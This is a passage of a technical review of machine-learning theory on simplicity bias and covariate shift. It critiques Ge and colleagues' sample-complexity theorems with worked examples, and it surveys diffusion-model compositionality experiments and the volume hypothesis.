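The trial with α = 0 is a better control. Its network is trained on the identity map at all eight corners, so it has as many examples as the rivals and differs from them only in the outputs. If its norm were lower than those for the other values of α, the norm would distinguish the true function from false ones. The difference between its norm and that of the source-only network would show how much the extra examples alone add. Ge and colleagues plot the α = 0 trial with the other ten, but in the text they even list it among the non-generalisable maps. They draw no conclusion from it there and base their argument on the unequal comparison.

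Even a control with a favourable result would cover only the rival models that the researchers chose to build, but the theorem that these experiments motivated assumes something about every source-compatible model.

### Other tests of combination in diffusion models

The circle experiment takes its network design from *Compositional abilities emerge multiplicatively* (2023), in which Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on synthetic images. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), Jeong, Uselis and colleagues report that this work and its successors found that the ability to recombine attributes emerges, though mostly in scenes with a single object. They tested scenes with several objects, using two attributes with ten values each. They held out up to eight diagonals of the ten-by-ten grid of combinations and kept the number of training images roughly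 constant. Performance on the missing combinations fell as they held out more. Matching colours to objects was easiest, counting was harder and spatial relations were hardest.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, give figures for simple shapes on small images. They trained models from scratch on 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible combinations of two attributes, making sure that every single value appeared in training. All the models in this table scored 100% on the combinations they had seen:

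| Attributes combined | Attribute scored on unseen combinations | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

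(In the last row, most of the samples showed objects that touched and merged.)

More images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain, as one would expect if the remaining uncertainty is between models that already agree on the source.

The results for single attributes are more informative about simplicity bias. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models, each with a different random seed, to draw arrows at every angle from 45° to 315°, then tested them on the missing angles around 0°. All were perfect on the training angles. Outside them, four had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 30° near 0°. For a fixed measure of simplicity, the simplest function that fits is the same for every seed, unless there is a tie, so models that behave this differently can't all have found it. Training may still favour simple functions, but here it did not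 do so reliably enough to determine how the models behaved at the missing angles.

The architecture also matters. A U-Net, an older type of image network, scored 11.2% on the missing angles, while the transformer used in the main experiments, which is about the same size, averaged 68.0%. When the task was to draw more or fewer objects than in training, the U-Net scored higher, at 79.6% against 52.5%. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) found that separate diffusion models combine conditions less effectively than one model trained on all of them.

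Generating new combinations of attributes is harder with photographs than with circles. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) used faces with three yes/no attributes, which again give eight classes, and tested a diffusion transformer on a class that differs in two attributes from every training class. For only 27 of 100 generated images did the nearest real face belong to the requested class. Guessing among eight equally common classes would give 12.5.

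None of these studies measured whether the failing models were more complex than the correct one. Some failures may occur because the correct rule isn't the simplest under whatever measure of simplicity training favours, and others because training doesn't find the simplest rule.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested a more specific property, namely whether the denoising step at each place in the image depends on only a few pixels and a few of the requested conditions. Only the models with this property could draw scenes with more objects than they had seen in training. Enforcing the property in a failing model made it succeed. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of norms between trained networks, because the experiment changes the proposed cause and measures the effect. The property is closer to the number of features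 used than to the size of the weights.

### What networks with random weights compute

A network could have a simplicity bias before any training, because many settings of its weights compute the same function. For example, a chain of three ReLU units might have one input and weights that are each equally likely to be positive or negative. The first unit never outputs a negative number, so if the second or third weight is negative, the final output is always zero. Three quarters of the weight settings therefore compute the same constant function.

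In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (journal version 2025), Mingard and colleagues drew networks at random and found that the probability of a function can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). When they moved the networks into a "chaotic" regime, this bias towards simple functions weakened and generalisation got worse.

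Such a bias can replace a restriction to a small class of rules. Suppose a learner uses guess-and-check, drawing random weights until the network fits all the training data. If a single draw computes the correct function with probability p, the learner needs about 1/p draws on average to find it, so it tries at most about that many different functions. Pakman and colleagues explain that ln(1/p) then roughly takes the place of ln|H| in the classical bound. With p = 10⁻¹⁰, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives about 2,600 examples, no matter how many functions the network could represent.

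That argument is about in-distribution error, but random draws would also affect out-of-distribution error. Suppose random weights compute the correct cat and dog rule 1,000 times as often as the XOR rule. Both rules fit every photo with a red pixel, so the correct rule is 1,000 times as common among the random networks that fit, whether they fit ten such photos or ten million. This ratio depends on the architecture and how the weights are drawn, not on the source data, and it could just as well favour the wrong rule.

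### The volume hypothesis

Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, so it may add its own bias. The volume hypothesis holds that this bias is secondary, and that gradient descent finds weights that generalise well because they take up far more of weight space than the other weights that fit the training data.

Earlier tests gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) used guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples and got networks that generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a method from molecular dynamics, and usually found that typical networks with low training loss did at least as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference.

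Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that they could study generalisation by counting networks. The smallest had 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings. Almost none of these fit the data, so they sampled them with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running estimate g of how many networks have each pair of training and test accuracies. It always accepts a move to a rarer pair, and accepts a move to a more common pair with probability g(old)/g(new). The walk then spends about the same time at every pair, including the rare ones, and g approaches the true relative counts.

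The table shows the results for the smallest network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The middle columns give test accuracy, and the last column gives the random networks' error rate divided by that of gradient descent.

| Training examples | Most common accuracy among random networks that fit | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
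| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Random networks that fit the training data do much better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the architecture helps even without training. The advantage of gradient descent on MNIST fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes the main influence as the data grow.

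The ratio of error rates supports this for Fashion-MNIST but not for MNIST. With 30 MNIST examples, a typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as a trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The ratio was also higher at 600 than at 30 for the other two networks tested on MNIST. The gap in percentage points shrinks partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy.

All these accuracies are for new images from the same collection as the training images. The experiment also did not measure the complexity of the functions, although Pakman and colleagues regard the volume effect as a consequence of simplicity bias. Repeating the count with a shifted test set would show whether the typical network that fits the source also does well on the target.

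### When exact data leave only one function

Sometimes the data pick out the correct function without any preference for simplicity. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider a "teacher" network that produces the outputs and a "student" network that can reproduce the teacher exactly. The student has D adjustable parameters. The settings that reproduce the teacher form a set of dimension D₀, which is the number of directions in which one can change the parameters without changing the function. They prove that a randomly chosen interpolator has a generalisation error of exactly zero, with probability 1, once the number of examples satisfies

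n ≥ D − D₀ + 1.

Each example adds an equation that the parameters must satisfy, so the set of wrong settings that still fit loses at least one dimension. After enough examples, its dimension is below D₀. The wrong settings then take up no volume among the interpolators, just as a line takes up no area in a plane, so a randomly chosen interpolator will not be one of them.

The cat and dog model w1·x1 + w12·x1·x2 has D = 2, and only w1 = 1, w12 = 0 matches the true function, so D₀ = 0 and three examples suffice. If both inputs vary continuously, each example with x1 ≠ 0 requires w1 − 1 + w12·x2 = 0, so two such examples with different values of x2 already determine the correct weights. With x2 fixed at +1, as in the original photos, every example gives the same equation. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the inputs to have a probability density.

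Yoshida and colleagues state their result for in-distribution error, but their proof also has implications for out-of-distribution error. They assume the networks are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. This holds for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid but not for ReLU. If two analytic functions agree on a small region of a connected input space, they agree on all of it. Source inputs from a small region can therefore determine the teacher's outputs on a distant target, even if the student chooses among interpolators at random.

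For deep linear networks, the number of examples needed is at most one more than the number of parameters in the teacher, however large the student is. With other analytic activation functions, the bound grows with the student's width. For a teacher with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, the bound is 157 examples for a student with 100 hidden units and 1,057 for one with 1,000. This is still far below the larger student's 12,001 parameters.

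The result depends heavily on exact fit and noiseless outputs. Suppose x2 varies in training, but only between 0.99 and 1.01, and x1 is +1 or −1 as before. The half-and-half model ½·x1 + ½·x1·x2 then differs from the truth by at most 0.005 on the source. But at x2 = −1 it outputs 0 for both cats and dogs. If the outputs had noise of standard deviation 0.1, detecting the difference on the source would take thousands of examples.

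Yoshida and colleagues also prove a version for networks that fit only approximately, meaning that their parameters are close to those of an exact interpolator. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this. In their experiments, they accepted networks with a training loss below 0.01, and test losses on the same distribution were low once the number of examples passed the bound. The half-and-half model would also meet the training-loss threshold, with a loss of at most 0.0000125, even though its parameters are 0.71 away from the only correct setting.

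## Sample complexity when the true model is simpler by a fixed margin

Suppose the true model is simpler than every other source-compatible model by at least a fixed margin Δ. Ge and colleagues prove that regularised maximum likelihood then finds the true model and that the excess risk shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

### The formal problem

A model has d real parameters, β, which determine the probability f(y | x; β) of each output y given each input x. The family of models is well-specified, meaning that some parameters β* give the true probabilities. Under covariate shift, β* is correct on both the source and the target.

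The source-compatible parameters, including β*, form a set B_S. β* has the lowest R in this set, and Ge and colleagues also assume that it alone has the lowest expected loss on the target. The simplicity gap is

Δ = the smallest value of R(β) − R(β*), over all β in B_S other than β*.

Regularised maximum likelihood returns the estimate β̂, the minimiser of ℓ_n(β) + λR(β), where ℓ_n is the average training loss.

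An example with a single parameter has all these ingredients. Let β be a number between 0 and 4, and let the output have a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean

(β − 2)²·x + β·(1 − x).

Suppose every source input is x = 1, where the mean is (β − 2)², and every target input is x = 0, where the mean is β. The true value is β* = 1, so both means are 1. The rival β = 3 also gives a source mean of 1, so no amount of source data can distinguish it from the true value, but it predicts a target mean of 3. With R = β², the true model has R = 1 and the rival has R = 9, so the margin is Δ = 8.

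The loss is half the squared error plus a constant, so the excess risk of β on the target is ½(β − 1)², which is 2 for the rival.

### Fisher information and the case without rivals

The source data determine β more precisely when the expected source loss rises more sharply as β moves away from β*. The Fisher information measures this sharpness. The source Fisher information, I_S, is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected source loss at β*, and the target Fisher information, I_T, is the same matrix for the expected target loss. In the example, the expected source loss is ½((β − 2)² − 1)² plus a constant, and its second derivative at β* = 1 is 4, so I_S = 4. For the target, the second derivative of ½(β − 1)² is 1, so I_T = 1.

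The two matrices have different jobs. When n is large and β* has no rivals, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate has a covariance of about I_S⁻¹/n, so a sharply curved source loss means a precise estimate. I_T converts an error in the parameters into a cost on the target, which is about ½(β̂ − β*)ᵀ I_T (β̂ − β*). Averaging this cost over the random error gives

expected excess risk ≈ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / (2n),

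where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If we limit β to the range from 0 to 2 in the example, which removes the rival, the trace is 1/4 and the expected excess risk is about 1/(8n).

An earlier paper by three of the same authors, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023), turned this approximation into a theorem. It proves that once n exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, maximum likelihood with no penalty and no target data has an excess risk of at most c·Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)·log(d/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where c is an unspecified constant.

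They also prove that for any estimator, there are true parameters for which the expected excess risk is at least about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n), again for large enough n. Plain maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to constants and a logarithmic factor, which means that no method has a better worst case by more than those factors.

In linear regression, suppose the source inputs have d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, while the target inputs have mean vector α and variance σ² in each coordinate. The trace is then ‖α‖² + σ²d. With 10 coordinates and no shift, it equals 10. Moving the target mean a distance of 10 from the source mean raises it to 110, so the same accuracy takes about 11 times as many examples.

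In the one-parameter example, plain maximum likelihood works on the target when the rival model is absent, even though it fits only the source, because the same β governs the source and the target. Reweighting the training examples to resemble the target is impossible here, because the source never produces the target's input and every weight would be zero.

That argument fails if the family doesn't contain the true model. For example, the straight line that best fits a curve on the source inputs may fit it badly on the target inputs. Ge, Tang and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong answer in cases where the weighted version converges to the right one. They argue that very large models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified. But large models are also the most likely to have many source-compatible parameters, which the 2023 theorem doesn't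 allow. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) adds that the result is for low-dimensional models, which have few parameters relative to the number of examples. The theorem with rivals is also limited to such models.

### The bound with rivals

For the case with rivals, Ge and colleagues set the strength of the penalty to

λ = (8B0/Δ)·√(log n / n),

where B0 measures how far the training loss can stray from the expected loss by chance. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the following bound on the excess risk of β̂, with probability at least 1 − n⁻¹⁰ and n above a threshold:

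excess risk ≤ c · [ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)·log n / n + B0²·‖I_T^(1/2) I_S⁻¹ ∇R(β*)‖²·log n / (Δ²n) ].

The first term is the cost of estimating β* from noisy data, which a learner would pay even with no rivals.

The second term is the increase in target loss caused by the penalty. When the slope ∇R(β*) at the true model is nonzero, adding λR to the loss shifts the estimate from β* towards simpler models by about −λI_S⁻¹∇R(β*), and I_T converts this shift into additional loss on the target. A smaller gap Δ requires a larger λ, so halving Δ makes the second term four times as large. Multiplying R by 10 leaves the term unchanged, because Δ and ∇R(β*) both become 10 times as large. The term is zero if R is flat at the true model, as in the cat and dog example with R = w12².

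Both terms shrink in proportion to (log n)/n, so above the threshold, halving the excess risk takes slightly more than twice as many examples. The formula for λ uses Δ, which a learner with only source data usually doesn't know.

### What the theorem assumes

Besides the conditions on R, which must be convex and smooth, the theorem needs five further conditions on the loss and the sample.

**The training loss must be close to the expected loss at every β at once.** With probability at least 1 − n⁻²⁰, the two must differ by at most B0·√(log n / n) for all β. Ge and colleagues describe this as a standard condition that usually holds when the loss and its derivatives are bounded. It is still a strong condition. In ordinary linear regression with squared error, chance differences between training and expected loss grow without limit as β grows, so no finite B0 works for all β. The one-parameter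 example restricts β to between 0 and 4 because it has the same problem on the whole real line. The 2023 theorem requires this kind of closeness only for the first and second derivatives at β*, and it covers linear regression.

**The curvature of the loss must not change abruptly.** A constant B3 bounds its third derivative. Ge and colleagues call this condition mild. It is mild for smooth models on a bounded range, but it fails at the kinks of a ReLU network.

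The expected source loss must be at least G above its global minimum at every local minimum that isn't global, and at every β far enough from zero. Otherwise the learner could choose a model that is slightly wrong on the source, either by chance or because it is simpler. The example meets this condition because its expected source loss has minima only at 1 and 3. For a large neural network, the condition concerns the whole loss surface and is hard to check.

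**The source loss must curve upwards, with curvature at least α > 0, in every direction at every source-compatible parameter.** Source-compatible parameters must therefore be isolated points, like 1 and 3 on a line. The cat and dog model fails this condition because its source-compatible weights form the whole line w1 + w12 = 1. ReLU networks also fail it because rescaling their layers doesn't change the function. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the small ReLU network in Ge and colleagues' experiment on the corners of a cube.

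**There must be enough examples.** The threshold is a polynomial in about a dozen constants. One of its terms contains (B0/Δ)⁹, so halving the gap Δ multiplies that term by 512. When there is only one parameter, another term is B3⁹. In the example, the third derivative of the source loss is 12(β − 2), which reaches 24 in magnitude at the ends of the range, so this term is 24⁹, or about 2.6 trillion. The theorem gives no guarantee below that many examples (times an unspecified constant), although a few dozen are enough to estimate β quite well. The threshold reflects how the proof works and is unsuitable for deciding how much data to collect.

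The theorem also assumes the exact minimiser of ℓ_n + λR, which can be hard to find. In the example, when λ is small, the penalised loss still has a local minimum close to β = 3. Gradient descent that starts at β = 4 will stop at that minimum, with an excess risk near 2, however many training examples it has.

### How the proof works

The first part of the proof shows that the estimate must lie near some source-compatible parameter. Since β̂ minimises the penalised training loss, its value there is no higher than that of β*. Replacing training losses by expected losses costs at most B0·√(log n / n) each time, so

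expected source loss of β̂ ≤ expected source loss of β* + λR(β*) + 2B0·√(log n / n).

The last two terms shrink to zero as n grows, so β̂ must be nearly as good as β* on the source.

Ge and colleagues place a ball of radius D around each source-compatible parameter, with D small enough that the curvature stays above α/2 inside each ball. The expected source loss on the surface of a ball is then at least αD²/4 above its minimum, which is too high for β̂ once n is large. If β̂ lay outside all the balls, the source loss would have a local minimum there less than G above the global one. The assumption about bad solutions rules this out.

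The second part rules out the balls around the rivals. D is also small enough that R can't fall by more than Δ/4 between a rival and any point in its ball. Every point there is therefore less simple than β* by more than Δ/2, so its penalty is larger by more than λΔ/2. Chance can lower its training loss relative to that of β* by at most 2B0·√(log n / n). With the chosen λ, λΔ/2 is 4B0·√(log n / n), twice that amount, so β̂ must lie in the ball around β*. The formula for λ comes from this step.

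The third part bounds the distance from the estimate to β*. At a distance r from β*, the expected source loss is at least αr²/4 higher than at β*. The uniform bound on chance differences limits this excess to order 1/√n, so r is at most of order n^(−1/4) (ignoring logarithms here and below). But chance differences are much smaller between nearby models, and near β* they are of order r/√n. The effect of the penalty is also of order r/√n. The excess loss, which is at least of order r², therefore can't exceed order r/√n, so r is at most of order 1/√n.

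This close to β*, the penalised training loss is almost a quadratic function, with its minimum at β* + z, where

z = −I_S⁻¹g − λI_S⁻¹∇R(β*).

Here g is the slope of the training loss at β*. It would be zero with unlimited data, so it contains only noise. The target loss has its minimum at β*, so a displacement of z from β* raises that loss by about ½zᵀI_T z. This increase is quadratic in z, so an error of order 1/√n in the parameters becomes an excess risk of order 1/n. The noise in z produces the first term of the bound, and the penalty produces the second.

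### The cost of the penalty in the example

Near β = 1 in the one-parameter example, the slope of the expected source loss is about 4(β − 1), and the slope of λβ² is about 2λ. The two cancel when β = 1 − λ/2. The penalty therefore shifts the estimate by −λ/2, which adds ½(λ/2)² = λ²/8 to the target risk. With no noise in the average output, the exact results are:

| λ | Estimate of β | Excess risk on the target | λ²/8 |
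|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.0338 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 0.00100 | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.0000122 | 0.0000125 |

The approximation is good once λ is small, and it agrees with the theorem. The quantity I_T^(1/2) I_S⁻¹ ∇R(β*) is 1 × ¼ × 2 = ½, and its square is ¼. Since Δ = 8, the theorem sets λ² to B0²·log n / n. The second term of the bound is then λ²/256. The actual excess risk from the penalty, λ²/8, is 32 times larger, and the constant c absorbs this factor. Because the theorem's λ is 8B0/Δ times √(log n / n), the factor is 32 for every gap Δ.

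The size of B0 matters a lot in practice. B0 has to be about 20 to keep the training loss within its bounds for all β from 0 to 4 with probability 1 − n⁻²⁰. With a million examples, λ is then about 0.074, the estimate settles near 0.966, and the penalty adds about 0.0006 to the error. Noise alone would add 0.000000125, so the theorem's recommended penalty accounts for more than 99.9% of the error.

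### What "sharp" covers

Ge and colleagues describe their results as the "first sharp sample complexity guarantees" for learning the true, simple model. A sharp bound is one that no method could improve by more than a constant or a logarithm. The evidence they give for this is the case with no rivals. Δ is then infinite, λ is zero and the second term disappears, which leaves the bound of the 2023 paper, and that paper's lower bound shows that it is the best possible. (The new theorem doesn't quite contain the old one, because it still demands uniform closeness of training and expected loss.)

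The first term is also unavoidable in many problems that have rivals. The lower bound that Ge, Tang and colleagues proved doesn't require a unique source-compatible parameter, although it requires the target risk to be a convex function of β.

There is no comparable proof that a learner must incur the second term, an error proportional to 1/(Δ²n), and in the one-parameter example it needn't. The values 2 − s and 2 + s give the same source mean for every s, so they have the same training loss on every dataset, and any positive λ makes the learner prefer the lower value. With λ = 1/n, the penalty would add about 1/(8n²) to the error, which is negligible next to the 1/(8n) from noise.

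This extends beyond the symmetrical example. In a well-specified family, every source-compatible parameter gives the same probabilities as β* on source inputs, so its training loss is always identical to that of β*. A rival can achieve a lower loss only through a slight shift that fits the noise, and the usual theory of maximum likelihood puts that reduction at order 1/n. The proof allows for a reduction of order 1/√n because it relies on the uniform bound. If the derivatives of the training loss are as well behaved near the rivals as near β*, a λ of order (log n)/(nΔ) should be enough to rule the rivals out. The second term would then shrink roughly as 1/n², and for large n the bound would hardly depend on Δ.

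### Different parameters, same predictions

Phase retrieval is the problem of recovering β from noisy measurements of (βᵀx)². Since squaring removes the sign, β* and −β* give identical predictions for every input and have the same squared norm. By the definition of Δ, −β* is a rival with a gap of zero, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though a learner that returned −β* would make no mistakes.

Ge and colleagues raise this limitation using a version of the problem in which the first coordinate of every source input is zero. They suggest treating two parameters as one if both have the same loss on every possible source and target example and the same value of R. They expect their theorems to hold for these groups of parameters, but leave the proof to future work. As a precedent, Ge, Tang and colleagues proved a bound for phase retrieval when the only rival to β* is −β*, even though their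 general theorem assumed a unique minimum.

Neural networks have this problem on a large scale. Renumbering the hidden units changes the parameters but not the function or the norm, and 128 hidden units can be ordered in about 10²¹⁵ ways. The proposed grouping would merge all of these. It wouldn't merge networks that differ by a rescaling of their layers, because their norms differ. For example, a·ReLU(b·x) is the same function when a = b = 1 as when a = 1.01 and b = 1/1.01, but its squared norm is 2 in the first case and 2.0004 in the second. With b = 1/a, the difference shrinks to zero as a approaches 1, so even after the grouping there is no fixed margin between the simplest version of such a network and the next.

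## Sample complexity when rival models are almost as simple

Ge and colleagues prove a second theorem for near-ties, where no fixed margin Δ separates the true model from its rivals. It replaces the margin with a condition that any source-compatible model almost as simple as the true one must also be very close to it. This condition is so strict that, together with the theorem's other assumptions, it implies a fixed margin. Some cases without a margin can still be solved exactly. In these, a penalty on the norm works if the true model is the simplest, and otherwise leaves an error that no amount of source data removes.

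### A circle of rivals

Adding a second parameter to the one-parameter example gives a case with no margin. Let β = (β1, β2), with true value (1, 0). Let the mean output be (β1 − 2)² + β2² on the source input and β1 on the target input. The source mean is the squared distance from β to (2, 0), and its true value is 1, so the source-compatible parameters form a circle of radius 1 around (2, 0).

With R = β1² + β2², the simplest point on this circle is the one nearest the origin, which is (1, 0). The other points have the form (2 − cos θ, sin θ), and R is 5 − 4 cos θ there. In this section, Δ stands for the amount by which R at one particular rival exceeds R(β*). On the circle,

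Δ = 4(1 − cos θ),

which comes as close to zero as we like when θ is small. For example, the rival at θ = 0.1 has Δ = 0.02.

### The theorem for a vanishing gap

Theorem 4.2 keeps the earlier conditions on R, on the loss and on how closely training losses match expected losses. The source-compatible parameters no longer have to be isolated points and may form a smooth, closed and bounded surface, such as the circle. The source loss is flat along this surface but must curve upwards, with curvature at least α, in every direction perpendicular to it.

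The fixed margin gives way to a closeness condition. There must be a number τ ≥ 9 and a limit Δmax < 1 such that every source-compatible β0 with Δ ≤ Δmax satisfies

‖β0 − β*‖ ≤ Δ^τ.

At τ = 9, a rival with Δ = 0.1 has to lie within 0.000000001 of the true parameters.

The learner sets

λ = (8B0/Δmax)·√(log n / n^(1 − 2/(3τ))).

Once n is above a threshold, the theorem gives the following bound with probability at least 1 − n⁻¹⁰:

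excess risk ≤ c · [ Tr(I_T I_S†)·log n / n + B0²·‖I_T^(1/2) I_S† ∇R(β*)‖²·log n / (Δmax²·n^(1 − 2/(3τ))) ].

The second term shrinks more slowly than before. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, it falls as n^(−25/27) at τ = 9, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 12 times as many examples rather than 10 times as many. As τ grows, the rate approaches 1/n.

I_S† is the pseudoinverse of the source Fisher information. I_S has no ordinary inverse because it is zero along the surface. The pseudoinverse inverts the nonzero curvatures and leaves the zeros as they are. In the circle example, I_S has curvature 4 in the β1 direction and 0 in the β2 direction at β*, so I_S† has entries ¼ and 0. Directions that the source data can't measure therefore add nothing to the bound, even if the target depends on them. Only the preference for simplicity can determine the parameters in those directions, and the theorem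 relies on it to do so correctly.

The threshold on n is even less practical than in the fixed-margin case. One of its terms is (8B0·L/Δmax) raised to the power 24τ/(τ − 8), and this exponent is 216 at τ = 9. For the squared norm, L is 2, so the term exceeds 10²⁶⁰ when τ = 9 and B0 = 1.

### How the proof uses closeness

The proof first shows that the estimate lies in a thin tube around the surface. The source loss rises with the square of the distance from the surface, and sampling error and the penalty together can offset only a small rise. At τ = 9, the tube's radius shrinks roughly as n^(−0.23).

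Next, Ge and colleagues rule out the parts of the tube where R is too high. For a rival with a large Δ, the extra penalty exceeds any effect of chance on the training loss, just as in the fixed-margin proof. A rival with a smaller Δ has a smaller extra penalty, but the closeness condition means that it is very near β*. Chance then affects the two models' training losses almost equally, so the smaller penalty is enough.

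At τ = 9, the surviving rivals have Δ below roughly n^(−4/27). By the closeness condition, they then lie within about n^(−4/3) of β*, which is negligible next to the usual statistical error of order n^(−1/2). The rest of the argument treats the loss as quadratic in the directions perpendicular to the surface, as in the first theorem.

This proof works only if τ is large. Setting τ = ½ in the formulas would make λ grow roughly as n^(1/6) and the second term of the bound as n^(1/3).

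### Why the conditions bring the margin back

Weight decay on a flat set of solutions gives exactly τ = ½. Suppose the source-compatible parameters form a line or plane, and β* is its point nearest the origin. The step from β* to any other solution β0 is then at right angles to β*, so by Pythagoras

‖β0‖² = ‖β*‖² + ‖β0 − β*‖².

With R = ‖β‖², this means that Δ = ‖β0 − β*‖², or ‖β0 − β*‖ = Δ^(1/2). A rival at distance 0.1 has Δ = 0.01, and the theorem would require it to be within 10⁻¹⁸. (A full line also fails the requirement that the surface be bounded.)

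The closeness condition also fails on the circle, even though the circle is bounded. The squared distance from β* to a point on the circle is 2(1 − cos θ), which is half of Δ. At θ = 0.1 the distance is 0.1, but the condition at τ = 9 allows only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Other choices of R don't avoid the problem. The following argument, which checks the theorem's assumptions, is not from the paper, although its first step is an inequality that Ge and colleagues use in their proof.

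1. R has its minimum at zero and is smooth with constant L, so its slope at β0 is at most L‖β0‖. The surface is bounded, so this slope is at most some constant K for every source-compatible β0.
2. R is convex, so R(β*) ≥ R(β0) + ∇R(β0)ᵀ(β* − β0). It follows that Δ ≤ K·‖β0 − β*‖.
3. For a rival with Δ ≤ Δmax, the closeness condition gives ‖β0 − β*‖ ≤ Δ^τ. Combining this with step 2 gives Δ ≤ K·Δ^τ.
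4. If Δ were zero, the distance would be zero and β0 would be β* itself. So Δ is positive, and dividing by it gives 1 ≤ K·Δ^(τ−1), or Δ ≥ K^(−1/(τ−1)).
5. Every rival therefore has Δ of at least Δmax or K^(−1/(τ−1)), whichever is smaller. This is a fixed margin. By step 2, every rival is also at least a fixed distance from β*.

But a surface of dimension one or more contains points arbitrarily close to β*. The conditions can hold at the same time only if the surface has dimension zero, so it is a finite set of isolated points, as in the first theorem. In the circle example, K is 6. At τ = 9, every rival would need a Δ of at least 0.80 or Δmax, whichever is smaller. But the circle has rivals with every Δ between 0 and 8.

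The May 2025 version of Theorem 4.2 therefore seems to cover only the fixed-margin case. Ge and colleagues mention a possible extension to several surfaces a fixed distance apart. This extension would allow rival models to form surfaces, but β* would still have to be an isolated point.

Since β* is the simplest point on the surface, R has zero slope along the surface there. Unless the surface bends sharply, Δ then grows no faster than the square of the distance from β*, so τ can't be above ½. Lowering the required τ to cover such values would need a different argument in the proof.

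A measure that rises abruptly as soon as a parameter leaves zero could satisfy the closeness condition. One example is |β2|^(1/9) on a solution set where only β2 varies and its true value is zero. The number of features used would also satisfy it if every nearby rival used an extra feature, because Δ would then be at least 1 for all of them. Neither measure is both convex and smooth, so the theorem's conditions on R exclude them.

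The same difficulty affects the phase-retrieval example, in which the first coordinate of every source input is zero. Ge and colleagues attribute the failure of the closeness condition in this example to −β*, which their proposed grouping would merge with β*. But the first coordinate of β* is also zero, and changing it to t doesn't change any source prediction. The resulting rival has Δ = t² and is at distance |t| from β*, so it violates the condition whenever t is small. Grouping can't remove this rival, because its target predictions differ from those of β*.

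The paper was still in its first version in August 2025, and its last author, Chi Jin, still listed it as a preprint on his *statistical learning* page in February 2026. No correction or published review seems to have appeared.

### The penalty still works on the circle

The learner can succeed even when the condition fails. In the circle example, the training loss depends on β only through its distance r from (2, 0). Among parameters at the same distance, the penalty is smallest at the point nearest the origin, (2 − r, 0). Any λ > 0 therefore makes the learner set β2 to exactly zero.

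The one-parameter example remains, and there the error can shrink as fast as 1/n. The proof of Theorem 4.2, like the fixed-margin proof, allows for chance differences in training loss between source-compatible models, but these differences never occur.

### Linear regression with an unseen input

Linear regression allows an exact calculation in the flat case. Let

y = β1·x1 + β2·x2 + noise,

where the noise has variance 1, x1 is +1 or −1, and x2 is 0 in every source example. On the target, x1 behaves as before, and x2 varies independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Source data contain no information about β2.

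Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared norm. It chooses the coefficients b1 and b2 that minimise

(1/(2n))·Σ(y − b1·x1 − b2·x2)² + λ(b1² + b2²).

Since x2 is always zero in training, b2 appears only in the penalty, and the minimum has b2 = 0 for every positive λ. Setting the derivative for b1 to zero gives b1 = m/(1 + 2λ), where m is the training average of x1·y. This average equals β1 plus an error of variance 1/n. The expected excess risk on the target is therefore

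½·(1/n + 4λ²β1²)/(1 + 2λ)² + ½·β2².

The first part falls as 1/n as long as λ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The second part doesn't depend on n or λ. With β1 = 1 and λ = 1/n, the totals are:

| Training examples | True β2 = 0 | True β2 = 0.1 | True β2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00505 | 0.50005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.0050005 | 0.5000005 |

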